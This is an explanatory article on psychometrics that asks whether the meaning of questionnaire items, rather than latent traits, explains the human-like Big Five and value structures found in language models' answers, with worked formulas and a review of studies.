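# Does the meaning of questionnaire items explain human-like factor structure in language model answers?

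## How factor structure is measured in people and in language models

Psychologists measure personality, values and attitudes mostly by questionnaire. Respondents rate short statements, called items, such as "I am the life of the party", by how well each describes them, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A single rating is of little use on its own, so psychologists look for groups of ratings that rise and fall together across many people. They treat each group as a sign of one underlying characteristic, such as extraversion. The standard method for finding these groups is factor analysis, which dates back to work Charles Spearman published in 1904. Psychologists used it to develop the Big Five, the best-known description of human personality.

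Since about 2022, researchers have been giving large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same questionnaires they give people. Some report that the models' answers fall into the same groups as people's. The meaning of the items could produce this grouping even if the models have no personality traits. For example, "I get upset easily" and "I get irritated easily" mean nearly the same thing, so anything that reads English consistently will rate them alike. To judge whether meaning explains the human-like grouping, one has to know how the groups are derived from the ratings.

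### From ratings to factors

The raw data of a questionnaire study form a table with one row for each respondent and one column for each item. Take any two columns, x and y. Their Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

where xᵢ is respondent i's rating of the first item and x̄ is the average rating of that item. The top line is the covariance of the two items, apart from a constant. It is large when the people who rate one item above its average also rate the other above its average. The bottom line rescales the result so that it lies between −1 and 1. Correlating every item with every other gives a square table, the correlation matrix. A questionnaire of 50 items has 1,225 different pairs, and factor analysis works from those 1,225 numbers alone.

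Factor analysis rests on the assumption that a few unobserved variables, called factors, produce the correlations between items. Each item has a loading on each factor, a number that measures how strongly the item reflects that factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings, so items with loadings of .8 and .7 should correlate at .56. With several uncorrelated factors, the correlation is the sum of the products for each factor. The software searches for the loadings that reproduce the observed correlation matrix with the least error. The factor structure of a questionnaire is the number of factors and the list of items that load on each.

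A factor summarises correlations, while a latent trait is also supposed to cause the behaviours that correlate. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) gives psychology's usual definition of a latent variable as one that researchers cannot observe directly and measure through behaviours they assume it causes. A correlation alone does not confirm that assumption, because a correlation of .56 could arise from a shared trait that produced both answers or from some other reason the answers were alike.

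Choosing the number of factors involves more judgment than the printed results suggest. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the total variation it accounts for. An analyst can plot the eigenvalues in decreasing order (a scree plot) and look for the point where they level off. Parallel analysis is a more formal rule that keeps the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random data of the same size. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, factored the answers of 874,434 people to a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, and parallel analysis gave ten factors. They fixed the number at five because the theory has five. Every item then had its largest loading on the factor it was supposed to belong to, so these data support the five factors reasonably well, although the number was partly a decision. Yanitski and Westbury suspect that parallel analysis gave ten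 because the sample was so large. With so many people, the eigenvalues of random data are almost zero, and very small factors can exceed them.

The other step is rotation. Infinitely many sets of loadings reproduce a correlation matrix equally well, and the first set the software finds is usually hard to interpret. Rotation transforms the loadings so that each item loads strongly on as few factors as possible, without changing the fit. An orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, and an oblique rotation lets them correlate. Before the factor analysis, researchers often reverse the answers to reverse-keyed items. For example, agreeing with "I don't talk a lot" indicates less extraversion, so on a five-point scale each answer x becomes 6 − x.

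To compare the factors of two groups of respondents, or of people and a model, researchers mostly use Tucker congruence. Write down the loadings of the same items on one factor from each analysis, as two lists a and b. Then

φ = Σ aₖbₖ / √( Σaₖ² · Σbₖ² )

Suppose four items load .8, .7, .1 and 0 on a factor in one group and .7, .8, 0 and .1 in another. The congruence between the two factors is .98. If the second group's loadings were .1, 0, .8 and .7, it would be .14. By the usual benchmarks, values from .85 to .94 count as fair similarity, and analysts treat two factors as the same when the value is above .95. Yanitski and Westbury point out that these benchmarks come from experienced factor analysts who compared patterns of 15 or 20 variables by eye and disagreed a good deal, so they are rough guides for a questionnaire of 50 or 300 items.

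### The Big Five and Schwartz's values

The Big Five are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Typical items are "I sympathize with others' feelings" for agreeableness, "I get chores done right away" for conscientiousness and "I am full of ideas" for openness. The theory began with the study of words for character. Francis Galton estimated in 1884 that English has at least a thousand of them. Later psychologists took up the idea, called the lexical hypothesis, that a language will have words for the differences between people that matter most. They asked people to rate themselves or others on long lists of adjectives and factored the ratings. Lewis Goldberg showed in 1990 that ratings on the most comprehensive lists of English trait adjectives give the five factors. Questionnaires of full sentences came later. The most relevant here are the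 50-item set from the International Personality Item Pool, the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and the 300-item IPIP-NEO.

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values defines values as goals that guide a person across situations, such as security, achievement or having a good time, and arranges them in a circle. Neighbours on the circle, such as achievement and power, are compatible, and people who care about one tend to care about the other. Values on opposite sides, such as conformity and self-direction, conflict with each other, and their ratings correlate negatively. Much of the theory depends on these negative correlations, because without them the values would not form a circle. The current questionnaire has 57 items, three for each of 19 values, and respondents rate on a six-point scale how much they resemble a person for whom, say, a secure and stable country is important. Researchers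 test the circle with multidimensional scaling, a method related to factor analysis that draws the items or values as points on a map, close together if people rate them alike and far apart if they do not. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) uses human data from 49 countries that show this circular arrangement.

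### Measuring the meaning of items

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. It comes from a language model trained on very many pairs of texts to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Yanitski and Westbury used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which turns any sentence into 4,096 numbers. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula is the same as for Tucker congruence above, with the two embeddings in place of the two lists of loadings.

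In the 50-item questionnaire, the embeddings of "I get upset easily" and "I get irritated easily" have a cosine of .938, the highest of all 1,225 pairs. "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot" have a cosine of .63, even though people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. Embeddings reflect that both statements are about how a person behaves in company, but they poorly reflect that the two are opposed. The lowest cosine of any pair is .394, so even unrelated items are somewhat similar by this measure.

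The cosines between all pairs of items form a square matrix with ones on the diagonal, like a correlation matrix. Pellert and colleagues note that an item in a survey is a list of ratings, one from each person, while an item in an embedding is a list of coordinates. If one subtracts from each embedding the average of its own coordinates, the cosine between two embeddings is their Pearson correlation, by the formula given earlier. The software used to analyze survey answers can therefore extract factors from the cosine matrix, rotate them and compare them with human factors by Tucker congruence. However, a similarity matrix has no sample size, so tests of fit that need one are unavailable, and parallel analysis has to use random embeddings instead of random answers.

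The result is the semantic structure of the questionnaire, which consists of the number of factors in the item meanings and the items that load on each factor. A factor in this structure is a set of items about similar things. It cannot be anyone's trait, because the data contain no one's answers.

### A model's answers need a source of variation

If a language model answers the 50 items only once, the data table has a single row. Each rating then equals the average for its item, so every term in the correlation formula is zero and the correlation between any two items is undefined (zero divided by zero). A single profile can be high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, but it has no factor structure.

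Asking a model the same question again may not produce much variation in its answers. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared how often people and models give the same answer to two identically worded personality items. People did so about 73 percent of the time, a Qwen model 54 percent and a Gemma model 99 percent. Some models answered so uniformly that the benchmark could not compare their latent structure with the human one. To factor a model's answers, researchers have to make them vary, which they commonly do in one of three ways. The choice matters a great deal for interpretation, because a factor can only describe differences between the rows of data.

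When many models serve as respondents, each row of the data is a different model, which makes this design the closest analogue of a human survey. The models differ in many ways, including their training data, size, and the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item per request. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and found that a single component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variation in those scores. The component partly reflects how readily a model endorses statements about inner experience, a dimension no one would expect from a human sample. Earlier, Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment and Manipulation of Latent Constructs in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested 88 small public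 models with items on anxiety, depression and the sense that life is coherent. They deliberately made their prompts ambiguous, reasoning that all the models would answer a clear prompt in the same way.

In this design each model is one row, and fifty rows are few for a questionnaire of 50 items, let alone 300. Models from the same developer are also hardly independent of each other. Still, if models differ in lasting traits, this is the design in which those traits could appear as factors.

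In persona prompting, researchers ask one model to answer as many different people, so each row of the data is a persona. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) used personas to get as much variation as possible. Its prompts specified, among other things, a high, medium or low level of each Big Five trait, so the five dimensions were already in the instructions. Other studies use descriptions with no trait words. Either way, the factors describe how the model's portrayals of the characters differ. A model could therefore reproduce the human Big Five perfectly in this design without having a personality of its own.

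Researchers can sample one model repeatedly and treat each run through the questionnaire as a row of data. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. The rows differ only because of these random draws. Whether such data can contain any factor structure depends on how the researcher presents the items. If every item goes into a fresh conversation, nothing links a model's seventh answer to one item with its seventh answer to another, and their correlation should be zero apart from chance. If all the items go into one conversation, later answers can follow from earlier ones, and correlations may appear because the model keeps its text consistent.

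In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had each of 25 models answer every item 30 times, always in a fresh conversation, for about 258,000 responses. He split the runs into two halves of 15 and gave each run a weight of 1/15, so that each model counted as one respondent. The repetition made each model's position more precise but left the effective sample at 25. When he removed the variation between runs and factored only the model averages, the factors were practically the same (congruence of .990 or higher). Contreras wrote his items about the behaviour of chatbots, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and the five factors he found are not the Big Five. Parallel analysis had suggested 19 factors, but he regarded most of them as artefacts of method.

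A study that samples one model, using personas or repeated draws, finds a factor structure for that model only, and the structure can differ between models. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) factor-analyzed survey answers about study habits separately for each of five models. The theory behind the survey has five factors, and parallel analysis gave four for Gemini, five for Mistral and Claude, six for GPT and seven for LLaMa.

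### Human-like results from persona prompts

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) is the most influential report of human-like personality measurements in models. A journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 with the same main conclusions. The work covers 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. The newest, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so the figures are dated, but researchers still dispute them in later studies.

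Serapio-García and colleagues took 50 short self-descriptions from an existing collection of dialogues. The descriptions contain few trait words and mostly give everyday facts, such as that a character likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. The researchers combined each description with five phrasings of the instruction and five phrasings of the answer scale, which gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents. Each respondent rated 419 items from the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and tests of related matters such as aggression, mood and values. The models saw one item at a time, so no answer could influence another. They wrote no text. Instead, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers and took the most probable as its choice. Only the description and the phrasings, which stayed the same across items, linked each simulated respondent's answers.

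The results depended heavily on the model. In PaLM 62B, a base model (one trained only to predict text), answers to items measuring the same trait were barely consistent. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of that consistency for which psychologists usually want at least .70, ranged from −.55 to .67. In Flan-PaLM 62B, the same model further trained to follow instructions, the reliability figures averaged in the mid to high .90s. Correlations between scores for the same trait on two different questionnaires averaged about zero for the base versions of Llama 2. For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o they averaged .90, well above the correlations between different traits. Correlations with other tests also often resembled those in people. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at .74 with valuing achievement and at .73 with valuing conformity.

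All this is evidence that the scores are related to each other in a human-like way, but it is weaker evidence about factor structure, because each trait score averages items that a published scoring key had already assigned to that trait. A direct test requires factoring the items, which Serapio-García and colleagues did only in an appendix, "with great caution". For each of the 13 models whose data were suitable, they extracted five factors, chose the rotation that gave the most interpretable solution, and counted how many of the 300 items loaded on the factor expected from the human Big Five. The share was over 72 percent for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, and under 45 percent for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

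The best models came fairly close to the human factor structure, with the number of factors set to five beforehand. Serapio-García and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own data. Their 1,250 respondents are 50 characters, each repeated 25 times with changes of phrasing, and they judge that this is not the random variation between individuals that factor analysis needs. Some of the variation comes from the wording of an instruction or an answer scale rather than from differences in personality. The better models also scored higher on tests of reading comprehension and reasoning, and the researchers suggest that the same abilities let a model connect personality items with emotions and behaviour of related meaning. This suggestion is close to explaining the human-like pattern by the meaning of the items.

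Persona prompts did not always work at the time either. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) tried two kinds of persona with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and did not recover the expected factors.

### Five components in a model's use of trait words

Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, used trait adjectives instead of questionnaires. They showed a model a personal story, asked for one word to describe the writer's personality, and recorded the log probability the model gave to each of 100 adjectives from Goldberg's list, such as "talkative", "kind" or "sloppy". They did this for 208 stories, which produced a table of 208 rows and 100 columns. They then subtracted each adjective's average, because some words are more common than others, and applied singular value decomposition. For a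 table centred in this way, that is equivalent to principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. The first five components accounted for 74.3 percent of the variance, with a marked drop after the fifth.

That percentage measures how well five dimensions summarise the table, whether or not they have anything to do with personality theory. The evidence linking them to the Big Five comes from the loadings. Suh and colleagues match the components, in order of size, to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness. The agreeableness component is a good match, with "kind", "helpful", "generous", "considerate" and "warm" loading highest. Others match less closely. On the component matched to extraversion, the adjective with the highest loading is "careless", a conscientiousness word, and the one with the lowest is "introspective", an openness word.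 The ten highest-loading adjectives on the openness component include "anxious", "introverted" and "withdrawn" but no openness words, while "creative" and "imaginative" are at the opposite end.

In a further check, the sign of a story's score on each component predicted whether its author was high or low on the matching trait. Accuracy ranged from 73 percent for neuroticism to 90 percent for extraversion, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

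Another model, GPT-4, wrote these stories for an earlier study. Each story had to portray a prescribed Big Five profile, which set each of the five traits to one of two poles, such as extroverted or introverted. GPT-4 wrote ten stories for each of the 32 profiles, and 208 remained after those containing explicit trait words were removed. The stories therefore differed along five dimensions by design, so five large components would be expected if GPT-4 followed its instructions and the second model interpreted the stories reasonably well. The experiment is good evidence that models can recognise Big Five profiles in prose and match them with the right adjectives, but weak evidence that a model arrives at five factors by itself.

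## The argument from item meaning, premise by premise

The argument from item meaning is an objection to inferring traits in a language model from human-like factors in its answers:

1. The meaning of the items alone yields much of the covariance in people's answers.
2. Language models have learned what the items mean, and they have learned the questionnaires' published norms (the averages, correlations, factor assignments and scoring keys that appear in print or online).
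3. This knowledge is enough to produce the human-like factor structure in models' answers.
4. A result that one would expect whether or not a model has a trait is no evidence that it has the trait.

Therefore, human-like factor structure in a model's answers does not show that the model has latent traits.

Premise 1 began as a criticism of surveys of people. In *Measuring the menu, not the food*, Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon (2024) review studies that predict survey statistics from the text of the items. They conclude that many relationships psychologists report as discoveries follow from what the questions mean. They illustrate this with a survey about a lawn, in which people rate "The lawn is wet" and three statements about the weather. Latent semantic analysis, an early method that compares texts by the contexts in which their words occur, gives "The lawn is wet" a similarity of .80 with "It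 is raining", .73 with "It is snowing" and .44 with "The sun is shining". A real survey would probably give the same order, although the method used only text and no observations of a lawn.

The figure of .80 in this example reflects both the meaning of the two sentences and a fact about the weather. "It is raining" does not mean that the lawn is wet, but the method connects the two sentences because the people who wrote the texts knew that rain makes lawns wet. Similarities between personality items may also contain facts about people, which makes "meaning alone" hard to isolate.

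How much of the human covariance item meaning can reproduce has to be measured, and it differs between questionnaires. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) attributed the correlations in people's ratings of trait words largely to meaning, although only three of the five components from a language model matched the human ones. Premise 1 is about people, so it supports the conclusion about models only indirectly, by making premise 3 plausible. If meaning reproduced little of the human structure, a model that relied on meaning would not show a human-like factor structure, but one that had memorised which items belong to which factor still could, so the argument might hold without premise 1.

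Premise 2 is fairly safe for well-known questionnaires. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models which dimension each item of four popular questionnaires measures. The models averaged .94 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy. But the premise does not hold for all items. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), four Qwen models averaged .06 to .11 on the same kind of measure when the items came from a test based on generation probabilities instead of an established questionnaire.

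The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also the easiest to get wrong, because a model can represent what items mean without this being enough to explain its answers. Researchers can test whether it is enough by comparing the model with a semantic baseline, which predicts answers from item similarity alone. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, had three models fill in missing survey answers. In one survey, with a fifth of each person's answers known, the models did no better than a rule that picks whichever answer is most similar in meaning to an answer the person has already given. In most other conditions they did better. So similarity of meaning is sometimes enough to match a model's performance, and when it isn't, the model could also be using any of several other things.

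### Five sources of structure

Items can group together in a model's answers because they share words. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared simulated survey respondents with real ones and found this in the logs for a work-performance questionnaire. Its items on doing one's own tasks are worded like its items on contributing more widely. Given a detailed persona, a model would settle on "hardworking" and rate both sets of items in the same direction, which inflated the correlation between them. Models also sometimes chose a rating early, such as 4 for positive statements, and reused it for later items with similar words.

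Conceptual meaning is what an item claims, regardless of its wording. "I don't talk a lot" and "I keep in the background" share no content words, yet someone who agrees with one has good reason to agree with the other. Translation removes shared wording but leaves conceptual meaning mostly intact. Arnulf and colleagues cite a study in which similarities computed from English items predicted the answers of Norwegians who read the items in Norwegian.

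Memorised norms could lead a model to group items that are not much alike even in concept. The 50-item Big Five questionnaire scores both "I have a rich vocabulary" and "I have a vivid imagination" as openness, though many people have one without the other. A model trained on the scoring key might still rate the two alike because it has learned that they are scored together.

A model may also have learned how people's traits correlate from novels, case histories, advice columns and other writing about people. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu et al., 2025) gave models the answers of 816 Chinese participants to 20 Big Five items and asked them to predict each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, resilience and self-compassion. The correlations in Gemini 2.5's predictions followed the human ones closely (R² = .92), although they were about 1.4 times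 as strong. A baseline that used only semantic similarity did clearly worse. Liu and colleagues regard this as genuine psychological reasoning. Their experiment rules out simple similarity better than it rules out memorised norms, because several of the nine questionnaires are well known and their correlations with the Big Five have been published. Either way, the model is using knowledge about people, which it could have without resembling them.

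The remaining possibility is a disposition, a lasting property of the model that affects its answers to many items. The best candidate so far is the component that Plisiecki and colleagues partly trace to claims about inner experience. When they asked the models to answer as a typical human would, items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy were among those on which the models' disagreement shrank most. A score that weighted such items more heavily correlated at .86 with the component. The models seem to differ more in what they will claim about themselves than in how they represent a typical person. Two models from one developer can be far apart. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on the component and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, a gap nearly as large as the distance from the middle of the range to the bottom.

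Of these sources, only a disposition would be a latent trait of the model. The premises cover item meanings and published norms, but not knowledge of how people's traits go together. If the results of Liu and colleagues are typical, this version of the argument fails at premise 3 for some data, because meaning and norms do not produce all the structure. A defender can add knowledge of people to premise 2, and the conclusion still follows. But the argument is then not really about item meaning. It is that whatever models have learned from text about people is enough to produce the structure, which is more likely to be true but much harder to test.

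### Items on which the sources disagree

For most personality items, the five sources predict much the same grouping. For example, two statements about enjoying parties share words and meaning, belong to the same published scale, and have correlated answers in people. A useful test needs items for which the sources predict different groupings.

Yanitski and Westbury describe one such case, from work by Kojima and colleagues on 145 psychiatric symptom items in Japanese. Insomnia and physical symptoms formed a single factor in people's answers but not in the embeddings of the items. This is probably because the symptoms occur together in the same people, perhaps with a common physical cause, even though people don't describe them in similar terms.

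Suppose models answered three invented items of this kind: "I lie awake at night", "My back aches" and "I enjoy my meals". The table shows the correlations each source would produce, assuming that people who sleep badly tend to have more aches and enjoy their food less.

| Source of structure | Lying awake and backache | Lying awake and enjoying meals |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | About zero | About zero |
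| Conceptual meaning | Weak | Weak |
| Memorised norms | Positive if one published scale contains both | Negative if one published scale contains both, keyed in opposite directions |
| Knowledge of how people's traits go together | Positive | Negative |
| A disposition to deny having a body | Positive | Positive |

The item about meals is meant to separate knowledge of people from a disposition. A model that imagines a poor sleeper will probably give that character little pleasure in food. A model that won't claim to have a body will reject all three statements, and a more compliant model will accept all three, so the ratings will be positively correlated across models. A habit of agreeing with everything would have the same effect, and detecting it would require some items unrelated to the body.

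The table's row on knowledge of people applies to data from different characters, and its row on a disposition to data from different models.

### A model with no traits built in

A toy model shows how item meaning could produce factors by itself. It is an illustration of premise 3, and no one has shown that language models answer questionnaires this way. Let item i have an embedding uᵢ of length 1. Let respondent p have a random vector zₚ with the same number of coordinates, which represents how far the respondent leans towards each direction of meaning. The answer is

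xₚᵢ = zₚ · uᵢ + eₚᵢ

where eₚᵢ is independent noise with variance s². The product zₚ · uᵢ is large when the item points in a direction the respondent favours.

Now suppose that the coordinates of zₚ are independent and each has variance 1, so that zₚ has identity covariance. The covariance of the answers to items i and j is then uᵢ · uⱼ, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine similarity. Each answer has variance 1 + s². The correlation is therefore

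rᵢⱼ = cos(uᵢ, uⱼ) / (1 + s²)

In other words, the correlation matrix of the answers is the cosine matrix of the items, with everything off the diagonal shrunk by noise.

Take four items, two about being easily upset and two about being tidy. Let the cosine be .8 within each pair and .3 across pairs, and let s² be .25. The correlations are .8/1.25 = .64 within pairs and .3/1.25 = .24 across them. The eigenvalues of this matrix are

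- 1 + .64 + .24 + .24 = 2.12
- 1 + .64 − .24 − .24 = 1.16
- 1 − .64 = .36, twice

A common rule keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, since such a factor accounts for more variation than a single item does. Here the rule gives two factors, which together account for 82 percent of the variation. Nobody put two traits into the model, but a theory with two traits would fit perfectly. If each item loads .8 on its own factor and the factors correlate at .375, the predicted correlations are .8 × .8 = .64 for items on the same factor and .8 × .8 × .375 = .24 for items on different factors, exactly as in the data. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, respondents differ in 4,096 independent ways, none of which matters more than the others, so the two factors come entirely from the choice of items.

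The same formula implies that a disposition the model brings equally to every character has no effect on the factors in a persona study. Suppose one model plays all the respondents and adds the same leaning d to each, so that zₚ becomes zₚ + d. Every answer to item i then changes by the same amount, d · uᵢ. Correlations use only deviations from each item's average, so d cancels out.

Identity covariance is too simple for real questionnaires. For the opposed items "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot", with their cosine of .63, the toy model predicts a correlation of about .50 at the same noise, when the human correlation is negative. Let zₚ have a general covariance matrix S instead. The covariance of two items becomes

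uᵢ′ S uⱼ

and S determines which differences in meaning count for how much. Imagine that the two party items differ on one axis only. Both have a coordinate of .90 on an axis for being about behaviour in company, and they have .43 and −.43 on an axis for how outgoing the behaviour is. If respondents vary equally on both axes, the covariance is about .63. If their variance is 1 on the topic and 9 on outgoingness, it is about .81 − 9 × .185 = −.85, and the correlation, with noise, is −.31. The embeddings are the same as before, and S alone has reversed the sign.

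If S can be chosen freely, the model can fit a great many correlation matrices. A good fit therefore supports premise 1 only if S reflects "semantics alone", meaning that it contains nothing learned from people's answers. S may be the identity, or it may come from judgments about sentences. Yanitski and Westbury report that Hommel and Arslan (2025) retrained an embedding model on about 570,000 pairs of sentences that people had labelled as implying each other, contradicting each other or neither. The model learned to place contradictory sentences far apart, and up to that point it had learned only about language. Hommel and Arslan then trained it further on actual correlations between survey items. In the toy model, that step puts people's answers into S. The resulting predictions are still useful and need only the text of a new item, but they cannot show how much of the covariance comes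 from meaning alone.

A language model that answers a questionnaire has no such restriction, since its training text covers people and quite possibly the questionnaire itself. Premise 3 allows S to include all the learned information that premise 2 lists. A trait on which models differ would add extra variance c between models along some direction t. This would add c(t · uᵢ)(t · uⱼ) to the covariance of items i and j, which is the product of their loadings, as in ordinary factor analysis. If many of the items already resemble each other along t, the extra covariance strengthens a factor that item meaning would have produced anyway, and the factor structure alone may not show that the trait exists.

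### How much a human-like structure should change one's mind

Premise 4 is a statement about probability. The standard measure of how strongly a result E supports a hypothesis T is the likelihood ratio

P(E | T) / P(E | not T)

which is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds one gave T beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should give it afterwards.

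As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone gives a 20 percent probability, or odds of .25, to the hypothesis that a model has human-like latent traits. Suppose also that the chance of finding a human-like factor structure is 90 percent if the model has the traits and 80 percent if it does not, because item meaning and the model's other knowledge would nearly always produce the structure. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, so finding the structure raises the odds to .28 and the probability to 22 percent. If a model without the traits had only a 10 percent chance of showing the structure, the ratio would be 9 and the probability would rise to 69 percent.

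Only the denominator differs between the two cases. Premises 1 to 3 are in effect reasons to think that it is large. The example also shows that premise 4, as people usually state it, is slightly too strong. A result that is likely with or without the trait can still be weak evidence, unless the two probabilities are exactly equal.

A result that only one of the two hypotheses predicts can be much stronger evidence. Take the invented items about lying awake and enjoying meals. Suppose the chance that their ratings rise and fall together across models is .60 if models differ in their readiness to claim a body, and .05 if they do not. Observing that pattern would favor the first hypothesis by a ratio of 12, enough to raise its probability from 20 percent to 75 percent. This would support a disposition concerning bodily claims, but would not change the probability that models have extraversion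 or neuroticism.

A stronger form of the argument concludes that language models have no traits, which does not follow. If a human-like factor structure is about equally likely whether or not models have traits (a likelihood ratio near 1), finding one leaves a 20 percent probability that they have traits at about 20 percent. Only results that are improbable if models have traits could push that probability towards zero, and a human-like factor structure is not such a result. Yanitski and Westbury summarise the view of Borsboom and colleagues that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and causes the test's outcomes. On that view, neither a match with human factors nor a good semantic explanation of the match settles whether the model has an attribute that causes its answers.

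Psychologists have already debated the strong form of this argument as it applies to people. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, describe and criticise Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade's view that traits are largely a fiction created by raters. Shweder and D'Andrade had reviewed seven studies in which observers recorded behaviour as it happened and later rated the same people from memory. Correlations among the memory ratings closely followed similarity of meaning (an average of .75), while correlations among the immediate records followed it only weakly (.26). Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that observers who cannot remember which behaviours occurred together fill in the pattern from the meanings of the words, though they did not deny that people differ in stable ways.

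Romer and Revelle traced the gap to the way observers had recorded the behaviour. For each act, an observer ticked the one category that fitted best and left the rest at zero. An act recorded as "dominant" therefore counted as zero for "extraverted", although the two overlap so much in meaning that they should correlate at about .71. If each of eight categories is ticked once, every correlation between them is slightly negative, whatever the people were like. In their own experiment, Romer and Revelle had observers rate each act on all the categories immediately. These ratings also followed meaning, which fully accounted for the link between meaning and the later ratings from memory. This removed the main evidence that observers invent the pattern afterwards, but it did not prove that the people they watched had traits.

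## Predicting people's survey answers from wording, and the personality test that resisted

Much of the early evidence for premise 1 comes from surveys about managers and jobs. In 2014, researchers in Norway, the United States and Malaysia reported that text algorithms could account for most of the correlations in such surveys. The same algorithms failed almost completely on a Big Five questionnaire, the kind of test used in most studies of language models.

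### The semantic theory of survey response

In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) proposed that correlations between survey items may come mainly from overlap in the items' meaning, an idea they call the semantic theory of survey response. Nobody can know in advance how a person will rate "I like to work here", but that rating strongly limits how they will rate "I do not want to quit this job", much as anyone who agrees that today is Monday will agree that tomorrow is Tuesday. The theory concerns only such relations between ratings, and its proponents say in *Culture Blind Leadership Research* that they do not claim to predict how high the ratings will be.

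Psychologists accept some overlap in meaning within a scale, the set of items meant to measure one thing. Overlap between scales is a problem, because a correlation between, say, good leadership and effort at work is supposed to be an empirical finding. Researchers usually guard against this by using factor analysis to show that the scales are separate. Arnulf and colleagues argue that this safeguard fails, since items can load on different factors and still overlap in meaning enough to make their scales correlate.

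The theory goes back to Coombs and Kao, who argued in 1960 that factor analysis always yields an extra factor that comes from what the items mean to everyone. Coombs developed the idea into unfolding theory. Statements about a job, for example, can be arranged along a line from "I can't wait to leave" through "I don't mind either way" to "I would work here for nothing". A respondent chooses the statement nearest to her own position and likes the others less the further away they are, so folding the line at her position gives her order of preference. Someone who picks 4 on a five-point scale will find 3 and 5 about equally close, 2 further off and 1 furthest. People who love the job and people who hate it fold the line in different places, but they share an order of statements that comes from the language, and without it nobody could compare their answers.

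### How the algorithms compared items

A test of the theory needs a measure of similarity that owes nothing to respondents. Arnulf and colleagues used two, both much simpler than today's text embeddings. One was latent semantic analysis, which works in four steps:

1. Count how often each word occurs in each text of a large collection. This gives a table A with a row for each word and a column for each text. Common words get less weight.
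2. Split the table by singular value decomposition, A = USVᵀ, and keep only the k largest values in S. Each word now has k coordinates.
3. Combine the coordinates of the words in an item into one vector.
4. Compute the cosine between the vectors of every two items.

The second step lets the method match different words. Suppose one tiny text contains "doctor" and "surgery" and another contains "physician" and "surgery". In the table of raw counts, "doctor" has the row (1, 0) and "physician" the row (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. Keeping only the largest dimension changes both rows to (.5, .5), because both words occur with "surgery", and the cosine rises to 1. Analysts of real texts usually keep about 300 dimensions, so the effect is milder. In one widely used space, "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" have a cosine of .80 although they share no words, while "the radius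 of spheres" and "the music of spheres" have a cosine of .01.

The researchers built three such spaces from American business magazines, newspapers and press releases, about 300 million words in all. Their other algorithm, MI, uses WordNet, a database of word meanings that linguists compiled by hand. For each word in one item, MI finds the word closest in meaning in the other item. It then combines these matches into a score from 0 to 1, giving rare words more weight.

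Neither algorithm handles opposed statements well, and text embeddings have the same weakness. This matters for the Multifactor Leadership Questionnaire, in which employees rate their manager on 45 items, because 264 of its 990 item pairs correlate negatively in people's answers. The researchers therefore set some signs by hand, making the similarity negative whenever an item from the two scales describing passive or absent leadership was paired with an item from any other scale. This rule covered 255 of the 264 negative pairs, but it came from leadership theory, not from the algorithms.

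### What the percentages measure

Arnulf and colleagues then ran a regression in which each case is a pair of items:

rᵢⱼ = b₀ + b₁s₁ᵢⱼ + b₂s₂ᵢⱼ + … + error

Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between items i and j in people's answers, and each s is the similarity of the two items according to one algorithm. R² is the share of the variance in the correlations that the regression accounts for. *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses* explains that the researchers combined the algorithms because each is an imperfect substitute for a human reader. They repeated the analysis in four samples of Norwegians, who read the items in translation.

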